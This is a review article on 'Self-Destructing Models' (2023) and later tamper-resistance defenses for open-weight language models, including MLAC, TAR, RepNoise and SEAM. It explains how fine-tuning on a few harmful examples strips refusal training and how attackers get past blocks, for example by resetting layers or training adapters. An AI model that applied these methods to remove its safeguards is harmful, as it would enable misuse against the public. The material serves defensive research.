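# "Self-Destructing Models" (2023) and how defenses against harmful fine-tuning fared

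## What the 2023 paper proposed and why

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a way to release an AI model publicly while making it hard to adapt to chosen harmful uses. Anyone could still download the model and use it for ordinary work, but adapting it to a task its developer had blocked would take about as much effort as starting from scratch. The method worked on one small language model and one pair of tasks, and other researchers then applied the idea to large language models, where it has worked poorly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey that Henderson co-wrote, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that the best resistance outside testers have confirmed lasted only several hundred steps of hostile retraining.

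Peter Henderson, Eric Mitchell, Christopher Manning, Dan Jurafsky and Chelsea Finn, all at Stanford University, wrote the 2023 paper. Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) had presented a first version, also titled *Self-Destructing Models*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, and it already contained the definitions and the experiment. The 2023 version, which appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society, added a long review of policy and an argument based on the leak of Meta's Llama model.

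### Foundation models, open weights and fine-tuning

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. The term comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples include the language models BERT and GPT-3. A model's weights (or parameters) are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models now trail the leading closed models by only several months.

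The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. The training program processes the examples in batches, adjusting the model's weights slightly after each one to make the wanted answers more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters 10,000-fold and the memory requirement threefold. Reductions of that size make it easier for anyone to adapt a model, whatever the purpose.

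Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safer. In refusal training, they train a model on example answers and human judgments of its own answers until it declines harmful requests. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the industry's main protection against misuse.

### Why put a defense in the weights

Pretrained models make it easier to build both useful and harmful systems. "Self-Destructing Models" gives the examples of an oppressive government adapting a language model to identify dissidents and a rogue actor using an object-recognition model to turn commercial drones into weapons. Keeping models closed would prevent some of this misuse, but it would also prevent much of the independent research that open weights make possible, including safety research.

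Henderson and colleagues reviewed the tools meant to ease this tension and found that each fails once the weights are public. Export controls and access limits work by restricting who receives a model, which is no longer possible after one unauthorized copy reaches the open internet. This happened with Meta's Llama. Meta had made the model available only to approved researchers and government organizations (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*). On March 3, 2023, a week after the company began taking requests, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan (Computing, *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*), and from then on anyone could download and alter it.

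A license can forbid harmful uses, but it restrains only people who intend to honor it or whom the owner can catch, and a developer can't see what happens on a stranger's computer. Filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, work only if the user chooses to run them. A developer also can't take back a model that people have downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company reverted to an earlier version. It can't do this with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

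Unlike these, safety tuning is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model includes it, but retraining can undo it. Two months after the 2023 conference, Qi, Zeng and colleagues, again including Henderson, showed how little retraining is needed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They collected 330 harmful requests across 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the models' answers from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers with the worst grade. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. With a hundred examples, the Llama model's rate reached 80.0%. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents.

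A well-meaning user can also weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a popular set of harmless instructions, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8% and the Llama model's from 0.3% to 16.1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's starting figure is higher here because the researchers used a different system prompt.

In the same study, mixing 100 safety examples into the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate after the attack from 91.8% to 23.0%. A company that runs the fine-tuning on its own machines can require this mixture, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the safety examples out, which makes open weights harder to defend. But Henderson argued in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that a closed model has a risk profile closer to that of an open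 one if customers can fine-tune it.

If every outside control can fail, the last layer of defense has to be in the model's weights and has to survive retraining by an attacker. Qi and colleagues called the approach in *Self-Destructing Models* a promising direction for large language models, though they doubted that it could completely rule out misuse.

### Task blocking and the two costs

Henderson and colleagues called their goal task blocking, which means training a model so that it is hard to adapt to a chosen harmful task but still works for desired tasks. The resulting "self-destructing" model has weights that are a poor starting point for learning the blocked task. It cannot detect an attack, and it does not erase anything when misused.

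The attacker in this threat model holds the weights, has some examples of the harmful task, and may train however they like. Mitchell and colleagues write *F* for the set of adaptation procedures available to the attacker, such as fine-tuning under many different settings. The size of *F* roughly represents the attacker's resources. The defender acts only once, before release, and aims to make adapting the model to the harmful task take as much effort as starting from random weights.

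Two costs can rise in this way. The first is data. Foundation models are valuable largely because they learn a new task from few examples, so a blocked model should lose that advantage on the harmful task. For an attacker with *n* examples, the measure is

$$E^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta)=\max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta,D_n)\big)-\max_{f\in F} M\big(f(\theta_r,D_n)\big)$$

Here θ is the released weights, θ_r is random weights, D_n is the *n* examples and M is the score on the harmful task, such as accuracy. The first term is the best score that any procedure *f* reaches from the released model, and the second is the best score from a random one. (Mitchell and colleagues print "min" for the attacker's search, but a higher M is better for the attacker, so the search is for a maximum.) The difference between the terms is the advantage that the released weights give the attacker. Blocking succeeds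 when this difference is zero or less, and averaging it over several values of *n* gives an overall figure.

An example with invented numbers shows how the measure behaves. Suppose an attacker has 100 examples of a harmful task and four procedures to choose from, and reaches these accuracies:

| Procedure | Ordinary released model | Blocked model | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 59% | 58% |
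| B | 78% | 60% | 61% |
| C | 74% | 61% | 60% |
| D | 77% | 75% | 61% |

With only A, B and C available, the ordinary model gives the attacker a head start of 78 − 61 = 17 points. The blocked model gives 61 − 61 = 0, so the defense counts as a success. Adding procedure D raises the blocked model's best score to 75%, while the random model's stays at 61%, so the head start becomes 14 points. Averaging over the four procedures would hide most of this head start, because the blocked model's mean accuracy is less than 4 points above the random model's.

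The maximum over *f* makes this a worst-case standard, so one working procedure defeats the block, however many others fail. Qi and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between average-case safety, which concerns users who might remove a safeguard by accident, and worst-case security, which concerns any adversary. They compare a well-stated security claim to the rating of a burglar-proof safe, which certifies that the safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The set *F* in the 2023 definition corresponds to those tools. A measured head start of zero applies only to the procedures the experimenters tried, and another procedure may still succeed.

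Zero is also the best a defender can hope for in practice. A negative value would mean that the released weights hinder learning more than random ones do, and an attacker who noticed this could discard them and train from random weights instead.

The second cost is compute. Where examples of the harmful task are cheap and plentiful, even a random model may learn it in the end, and what a foundation model saves the attacker is computing. The compute measure therefore fixes a target performance *p* and compares the cost of reaching it:

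$$E^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta)=C(F,\theta_r,p)-C(F,\theta,p)$$

*C* is the amount of computing that an attacker using the procedures in *F* needs, which one could count in arithmetic operations, training steps, settings tried or hours. A perfect block would reduce the saving to zero for the harmful task and keep it large for desired ones. "Self-Destructing Models" defines this measure but does not test it, so all its evidence concerns attackers who are short of data. This is a large gap because, as Casper and colleagues point out, even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it unclear how far the need for training data holds attackers back.

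### What the authors expected of it

"Self-Destructing Models" proposed the approach only as an added layer of defense, to be used alongside access controls and to raise the attacker's costs for computing, data and skilled people. Henderson described the field in the Stanford HAI article as "extremely nascent".

The method protects only against harms that a developer can identify in advance, because blocking a task requires data that approximate it. Mitchell and colleagues left the model's creator to decide which tasks count as harmful, and offered no theory for deciding. They compared this work to red teaming, in which defenders act as attackers to find weaknesses first. A harmful use that nobody foresaw would remain as easy as before, unless it resembled a blocked one.

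Henderson and colleagues also expected adversaries to keep looking for ways around any block. Open weights favor the attacker, because a developer can strengthen the next release but cannot repair the copies already in circulation. The authors also warned of over-confidence. A developer who trusts a block too much might publish a model that it would otherwise have kept closed.

"Self-Destructing Models" proposed four directions for future work, each addressing a limit of its results. One was to test larger models, since the experiments had used a miniature version of BERT to save on computing. Another was to test related datasets, because an attacker will rarely train on the same data that the developer used to build the block, so a useful block has to carry over to other data for the same task. A third was to test stronger adversaries, including ones that train adapters, because the simulated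 attackers had used only ordinary fine-tuning with a search over settings.

The fourth was preserved fine-tunability. The experiment tested only whether the blocked model could still do the one desired task that its training had protected, not whether other people could adapt the model to new harmless tasks. Such adaptation is the main reason to release a foundation model openly.

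## How the training method works and what its experiment showed

"Self-Destructing Models" introduced a training method called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. Each training step simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model on the harmful task, then changes the model's weights so that the same attack would work less well. The simulated fine-tuning comes from meta-learning, and the aim of removing information from a network comes from an older technique called adversarial censoring.

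### Meta-learning and its reversal

Ordinary training looks for weights that do well on a task now. Meta-learning looks for weights that will do well after some further training. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the version that MLAC builds on, known as MAML. (Chelsea Finn went on to co-write "Self-Destructing Models".)

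MAML runs one training loop inside another. The inner loop takes the current weights θ and fine-tunes them briefly on a few examples of some task *i*. With a single step, this is

$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

Here L_i is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on task *i*. The gradient ∇L_i is the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss, and α sets the size of the step. The outer loop then tests the adapted weights θ′_i on fresh examples of the same task and adjusts the original weights:

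$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

β is the step size of the outer loop. The losses in this formula belong to the adapted weights, but the update changes the original ones. To compute it, the program has to work out how a small change in the starting point would have altered the result of the fine-tuning, which means taking a gradient through a gradient. Repeated over many tasks, this leads to a starting point from which a new task takes only a few examples and a few steps to learn.

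Finn and her co-authors illustrated the effect with sine waves. Each task was a wave with its own height and phase, and a small network had to reproduce the whole curve from a handful of points. After MAML training, the network could fit a new wave from five points, and when they all lay in one half of the range, it could still predict the other half. A network trained on the same kinds of waves in the ordinary way could not adapt from so few points.

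If training can find a starting point from which a model learns a task unusually fast, it may also be able to find one from which the model learns the task slowly. MLAC looks for such a slow starting point for the harmful task. *Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (Zheng, Yang and Yeh, 2024) later tried the same idea on image classifiers. In one example, accuracy on the restricted classes (devices) fell from 92% to 66%, while accuracy on birds and dogs fell by at most 3%.

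### One step of MLAC

The model's body, with weights θ, turns a text into a list of numbers that represent it, and a small output head turns those numbers into an answer. The harmful task and the desired task share the body but have separate heads. An attacker can always attach a new head, so MLAC has to make the body a poor basis for the harmful task.

A training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a fine-tuning procedure from a set that stands in for the real attacker's options. Mitchell and colleagues limited this set to ordinary fine-tuning with close to the best settings.
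2. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task for *K* steps. The copy starts with a harmful-task head and a learning rate (the step size) that earlier rounds of training have tuned in the attacker's favor.
3. The program measures the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful-task examples after each of the *K* steps, and averages the results.
4. In the outer loop, the program changes the original weights to raise that average while lowering the loss on the desired task.

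The update in the last step is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\left(\ell_{\text{desired}}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{(k)}_{\text{harmful}}\right)$$

θ is the weights that the developer will release, and η is the step size. ℓ_desired is the loss of the model on the desired task, without any simulated attack. ℓ⁽ᵏ⁾_harmful is the loss of the copy on the harmful task after *k* steps of the attack, and the sum divided by *K* is the average over the whole attack. The minus sign before this average reverses MAML. Where MAML moves the starting point to lower the loss after fine-tuning, MLAC moves it to raise that loss.

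The averaging matters because an attacker can stop fine-tuning whenever the results are best. If only the loss at the end of the simulated attack counted, training could still produce weights that give the attacker a good model halfway through.

The desired-task term is needed because the easiest way to make a network bad at one task is to make it bad at everything, and nothing else in the update discourages that.

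In the same step, the program also updates the harmful-task head and the attacker's learning rate, but in the opposite direction, to lower the harmful-task loss. The body therefore trains against an attacker that keeps improving. This makes it less likely that the defense appears to work only because the simulated attacker had a bad starting head or a poor learning rate.

This method takes more computation than normal training because the program has to trace the calculation back through every simulated step to compute how the starting weights affect the attack's result. This requires second derivatives, which Finn and colleagues said added significant computation in MAML. When they left out these derivatives in an image-recognition test, accuracy barely changed and computation ran about a third faster.

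### Why the output needs recalibrating

A model can have a very high loss on a two-way classification task and still contain everything an attacker needs. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that always gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that always puts 95% on the wrong answer has a loss of about 3.0. An update that simply raises the loss would therefore push a model toward confident wrong answers rather than toward guessing. But a model that reliably favors the wrong answer can tell the two classes apart almost perfectly, so an attacker would only have to swap the labels.

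Mitchell and colleagues prevented this by recalibrating the copy's outputs before measuring its loss. At each simulated step, the program finds the linear adjustment of the two outputs that best fits the correct answers, with every coefficient between −1 and 1. These limits allow swapping the outputs, which would lower the reversed model's loss from 3.0 to about 0.05, so that model would count as very poorly blocked.

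The program may also multiply both outputs by zero, which turns every answer into an even guess. Since it always picks the best adjustment, the recalibrated loss can never be higher than 0.69, the loss from guessing. To get close to 0.69, MLAC must leave the copy with outputs that no linear adjustment could make useful.

### The experiment

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, the smallest of 24 miniature versions of the language model BERT released with *Well-Read Students Learn Better* (Turc, Chang and colleagues, 2019). BERT-tiny has two layers and 4.4 million parameters, while the standard BERT-base has 110 million. GPT-3 is about 40,000 times as large as BERT-tiny. A test on such a small model doesn't show whether the method would work on models that people would want to misuse. A larger model may well contain more knowledge relevant to a harmful task and more ways for fine-tuning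 to reach it.

The data came from *Bias in Bios* (2019), for which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations to study gender bias in software that sorts people by profession. Each biography is labeled with the person's profession and their gender, as inferred from the pronouns. Identifying the profession became the desired task, and identifying the gender became the blocked one. This was mainly a convenient demonstration, but Mitchell and colleagues also gave a reason to want such a block. Where minorities face persecution, a government could find its targets with software that infers demographic traits from text.

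The original biographies made gender too easy to identify. A model starting from random weights could reach over 90% accuracy with only ten examples, presumably by relying on "he" and "she", so a pretrained model had almost no advantage for a defense to remove. Mitchell and colleagues therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", which made the task harder and pretraining more useful.

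A text can reveal a person's gender even without pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted first names, titles and pronouns from biographies, then trained new classifiers on 42,000 of them, with equal numbers of men and women. Depending on the type, the classifiers still identified gender 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" revealed it. The blocked task in the MLAC experiment therefore depended on faint cues, so a score near that of a random model means something different than it would on a task that a good model can do almost perfectly.

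The researchers ran MLAC for 50,000 training steps on one part of the data, then simulated an attacker who had between 20 and 200 labeled biographies from another part. The attacker could make 50 attempts at fine-tuning, and an automated search chose the settings for each, including how long to train and whether to freeze some of the layers. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and different samples of biographies.

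Some of these choices helped the attacker. In particular, the search for settings could use the full evaluation set, which is far more data than someone with 20 examples would have. Other choices helped the defender. The attacker's biographies came from the same dataset used in MLAC training, and every attempt used ordinary fine-tuning without adapters, as the simulated attacks had.

### What the attacker achieved

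At every data size tested, the attacker did about as well with the MLAC model as with a randomly initialized one, so starting from the released weights saved almost no data in learning to identify gender. This is the paper's main result, and it means the MLAC model meets the definition of a blocked model for this attacker and this task.

Adversarial censoring, an older method, had no visible effect. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) developed it to keep sensitive information, such as a person's race or gender, out of a network's internal representations. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the sensitive trait from the representation, while the main network is trained to make it fail. Adversarial censoring is the same as MLAC with no simulated fine-tuning steps and no recalibration.

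Adversarial censoring is too weak against an attacker who can retrain the model, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two sets of weights both have a gender loss of 0.69 on release, which is no better than guessing. After 16 steps of fine-tuning, the first set's loss has dropped to 0.40 and the second's only to 0.68. Adversarial censoring scores the two sets as equal because it measures the loss before any fine-tuning, while MLAC measures it during fine-tuning and scores the second set as better.

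Earlier evidence suggested that the method left information behind even in a network that nobody retrained. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used it to try to remove information about Twitter users' race from a network that classified the sentiment of their tweets. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, compared with 64.5% without censoring. The main network had learned to defeat one particular adversary, but a new one could still recover some of the hidden information. An attacker who can also change the main network's weights is in a stronger position than the new classifier was.

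Mitchell and colleagues compared versions of MLAC with 0, 4 and 16 inner steps to see how much the simulated attack contributed. With 16 steps, the attacker's results were close to those on a random model, even though the real attack could run for up to 1,000 steps. They concluded that meta-learning was necessary to block the attack. Recalibration helped less, improving the blocking modestly on average across the three versions, and they said only that it "may mildly improve" blocking.

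The gap between 16 and 1,000 steps is encouraging because it means that a defense can hold for longer than the attack it was trained against. Similarly, Finn and colleagues found that a network trained with MAML to do well after one step of fine-tuning kept improving with further steps. But the attackers in the MLAC experiment had at most 200 biographies, so a run of 1,000 steps goes over each one at least five times, and repetition adds much less than new examples would. The result is therefore weak evidence about how MLAC would fare against an attacker with thousands of examples. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) group MLAC with later defenses for large language models that also train against a short simulated attack. They argue that nothing enforces such protection once the attacker trains beyond the simulated length, although they did not test MLAC.

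### What happened to the desired task

After fine-tuning on a small number of biographies, the blocked model could still identify professions, and did so better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. "Self-Destructing Models" notes that the comparison was unfair because MLAC had already trained the blocked model, but not BERT-tiny, on the profession task. It treats the result only as evidence that some weights can resist one task and still be fine-tuned for another.

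That is useful to know because some occupations in these biographies are mostly male and others mostly female, so a network could easily have needed the same features for both tasks. But the experiment included no other harmless tasks, so it could not show whether MLAC damaged the model's ability to learn them.

### Resetting part of the network

"Self-Destructing Models" explains how the method blocks harmful fine-tuning by picturing training as a descent across a landscape whose height is the loss. For the desired task, the released weights sit on a slope that leads down to a good solution. For the harmful task, they sit in a shallow dip or on a flat stretch, where fine-tuning gets stuck well above the best solution. The experiment did not test this intuition about the landscape's shape.

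"Self-Destructing Models" concedes that this picture also suggests a way around the block. The good solution to the harmful task still exists, so an attacker could try to get out of the dip by resetting parts of the network, or in the extreme case most of it, to fresh values and training again from there. The paper argues that every reset throws away some of the expensive pretraining that made the model worth stealing or downloading, so the attack would still take more resources than it does on an ordinary model.

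How well resetting works for the attacker depends on how much of the network has to be reset. An attacker who must reset nearly all of it is training from scratch, which is what the block is meant to force. If resetting a layer or two is enough, most of the pretraining survives and the attacker has little extra work to do. Mitchell and colleagues did not include resets among their 50 fine-tuning attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. Their model also had only two layers, so even a test with resets would have revealed little about larger models.

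## Later defenses for large language models

Henderson and colleagues designed MLAC for a small model that picks one of two labels, whereas a large language model writes text by choosing each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of many thousands. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a large language model with 8 billion parameters. The adapted version worked poorly, so they developed TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which keeps the simulated attack but changes the defender's goal.

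### WMDP and unlearning

The blocked task was now a body of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous information but don't ask for that information directly, on the assumption that a model without the expert knowledge will also lack the dangerous part. Random guessing scores 25%. The researchers measured general knowledge with MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and left out those related to the blocked field.

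The usual way to lower a model's WMDP score is unlearning, or training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Fine-tuning tends to bring the knowledge back. RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of hazardous text, cut Llama's biosecurity accuracy from 70.5% to 31.2%. Attacks raised it again to an average of 64.9%, so most of the knowledge had evidently remained in the weights.

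### MLAC on a larger model

Reversing the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, made training diverge on Llama under a variety of settings. The loss has no upper limit, so the model can keep raising it by making the right token less and less probable. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore capped the loss at 11.76, the value for a model that gives all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. The cap plays the same role as the limit of 0.69 in the 2023 experiment, but they don't mention a counterpart to MLAC's recalibration step when describing their adaptation.

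With the cap, training worked, but the defense was weak and costly. These are the biosecurity results:

| Defense | General knowledge before attacks | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| MLAC, adapted | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| SOPHON, adapted | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

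The adapted MLAC did better in chemical security, where accuracy after attacks was only 33.6%, but its accuracy on general knowledge was again below 50%. SOPHON, which Deng and colleagues had developed in 2024 for small image classifiers and image generators, did not produce a usable model. Its accuracy on general knowledge was also close to guessing, so its low WMDP score is little evidence that the defense worked. Tamirisa and colleagues made both adaptations while proposing a rival method, so better versions may exist, although the team reported extensive tuning.

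### How TAR works

TAR starts with an unlearning step called Random Mapping, which trains the model to represent each token of hazardous text as a random pattern fixed in advance for that token. In a test of this step alone, biosecurity accuracy fell to 27.3%, but attacks raised it to 61.6%.

The next stage trains the model against simulated attacks, as MLAC does. Each attack is 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, drawn from a small set of attacks with different data and settings. Measuring the defender's loss at several points along each attack simulates attacks of different lengths with little more computation than one attack requires. The outer loop also trains on harmless text and keeps the model's representations of that text close to what they were before this stage.

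Tamirisa and colleagues judged that MLAC's second derivatives might not be feasible for a large model and used a first-order approximation from MAML, which leaves them out. Suppose the attack moves the weights from θ to θ′ = θ + δ, and the defender's loss on the attacked model is L. The exact gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta')=\left(I+\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta'}L(\theta')$$

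Here I is the identity matrix, and ∂δ/∂θ describes how the attack would change if it started from slightly different weights. TAR drops the ∂δ/∂θ term and keeps only the gradient at θ′. It therefore finds the change to the attacked model's weights that would most help the defender, and applies that change to the original model.

### Why maximizing uncertainty worked better

When Tamirisa and colleagues used the capped, reversed loss in the outer loop, the model learned to make the attacker's loss very high for the first few simulated steps. The loss then fell quickly, and the attack succeeded. They wanted the loss to stay high throughout, so they trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

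$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The model gives token *i* the probability p_i. Entropy reaches its maximum, also 11.76, when all tokens are equally probable. By the end of training, entropy was close to this maximum at every step of the simulated attack.

One likely reason for the difference is that a high loss requires only that the right token be improbable. A model can achieve this by assigning high probability to wrong tokens, while keeping the knowledge needed to distinguish right tokens from wrong ones. Maximum entropy requires the model to assign every token the same probability, so its output contains no information for the attacker to use.

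Averaging over the attack also creates a loophole when the loss has no cap. Losses of 40, 3, 2 and 2 at four points (invented numbers) average 11.75, so they look as good to the defender as a constant loss of 11.75, even though the attacker has nearly succeeded by the second point. Entropy can't exceed 11.76, so a few extreme values can't make up for low ones. The capped loss also prevents this, but it still failed at later steps, so the loophole can't be the whole explanation. Tamirisa and colleagues showed the contrast by experiment but did not separate its causes.

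### What TAR achieved

After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, the TAR model's accuracy in biosecurity averaged 35.2%, half the undefended model's 70.5%. It averaged 27.1% in chemical security and 28.6% in cybersecurity, both near guessing, although the undefended model scored below 50% in these fields to begin with. TAR lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 12.6 points when applied to biosecurity, 11.7 for chemical security and 7.5 for cybersecurity, while RMU lowered it by less than 2 points in each case.

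The resistance came almost entirely from the simulated attacks. Without Random Mapping, biosecurity accuracy after real attacks was 35.5%, nearly the same as with it, but accuracy before any attack was 47.3%. Random Mapping therefore mainly affects people who use the model as released.

The choice of simulated attacks also matters. One kind of attack broke earlier versions of TAR, restoring biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. After the researchers added it to the training set, it restored accuracy to only 29.7%, and the average over all attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. A developer can thus repair a known weakness before release, but this is also evidence that the defense depends on foreseeing the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR did not withstand attacks that train adapters, which "Self-Destructing Models" had named as a test for future work. They expected that later work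 could easily fix this.

TAR made some progress on another of the 2023 paper's goals, keeping the model open to harmless adaptation, though the test was narrow and covered only one new subject. Fine-tuning the biosecurity-protected model on economics raised its score in that subject from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal training. After fine-tuning, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded across five attacks, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. Many of the requests were disguised to get around refusals. Before any attack, the TAR model was less safe than the ordinary one, with 31.4% of harmful requests succeeding compared with 14.7%, and its score on a conversation test had dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. A developer would be giving up safety and quality in the released model for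 a small gain against attackers.

The claimed duration of TAR's resistance also shrank. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that the safeguards survived "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning and reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They reduced the claim to "hundreds of steps" in the final revision, dated February 10, 2025, and in the version published at the conference ICLR 2025, which tests against attacks of 500 steps. They did so partly because a data-loading tool had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in training. After they corrected the fault, resistance was consistent for 500 steps, but at 1,000 it varied with the order of the examples. Even 500 steps is almost eight times the length of the simulated attacks used in training.

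### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

Other researchers tried to do without simulated attacks. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, considered meta-learning potentially too expensive for large language models. Their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on. It minimizes

$$\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

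The first term is the loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign makes training raise it. ℓ_noise measures how far the model's representations of harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set the weight of each term. A representation that is pure noise contains no information about the text that produced it, and later layers cannot restore that information.

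The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then used a classifier to score its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. Without its noise term, RepNoise let the strongest attacks raise the score to 0.77. The defense also failed completely when the researchers kept the first ten layers unchanged during defensive training.

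RepNoise still worked against types of harm left out of its training when the examples came from the same dataset, but it could fail on the harmful requests that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had collected in 2023. This is a serious weakness because an attacker is unlikely to use the defender's data. Rosati and colleagues also found that stronger attacks with more data could defeat the method.

The defended model learned about as much as the ordinary one on five harmless text-writing tasks. But after training on one of these tasks, it was easier to attack, with a harmfulness score of 0.27. Ordinary fine-tuning of an open model could therefore weaken the protection.

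### SEAM: damaging the whole model

Attacks on TAR that failed to restore hazardous knowledge had the unintended side effect of leaving the model with poor general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues considered this the attacker's problem, but warned that ordinary users might damage their own models if hazardous text got into their training data.

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) presented SEAM, a method meant to ruin a model if an attacker trains it too hard on harmful data. They argued that earlier defenses, including the 2023 one, leave a model trainable on such data, so an attacker can succeed by training harder.

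It does this by setting two gradients against each other. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. An attacker moves the weights by −ηg_a, where η is the step size. For a small step, the effect on the harmless loss is approximately

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_a)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,g_a\cdot g_b$$

When the gradients point in opposite directions, g_a · g_b is negative, so each step toward the harmful task raises the harmless loss and makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM trains for this with a loss term that minimizes the gradients' cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). A second term raises the harmful loss in advance, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without it, the model's general abilities collapsed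 before any attack.

SEAM lowered Llama-2-7b's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks. Weak attacks left it mostly harmless. The strongest reduced its general score to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests. Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10% while its general score stayed above 30%, and reported that no attack in their main comparison met both conditions.

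One of their other results does meet that definition. In a test on types of harm that SEAM had not trained on, the weakest attack produced 11.7% harmfulness and a general score of 49.7%. That harmfulness is still much lower than the undefended model's 27.1%, but the result shows that an attack can fall between the two outcomes SEAM is meant to force. Wang and colleagues did not study attackers who pursue one harmful task while deliberately protecting the model's other abilities, and left them for future work.

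SEAM fits the name "self-destructing" better than the 2023 method does. Henderson and colleagues aimed to block one task, and their definition did not require the model to get worse at anything else. A collapsed model still meets that definition because it is no help with the harmful task. But only the attacker's copy collapses. Anyone who still has the original download can try a different attack, so each failure wastes one training run.

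### What slowing an attacker can achieve

The evidence for TAR, RepNoise and SEAM came from experiments, and there was still little theory behind the measure of required computation that "Self-Destructing Models" defined but never tested. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how far a defender can increase the number of steps an attacker needs.

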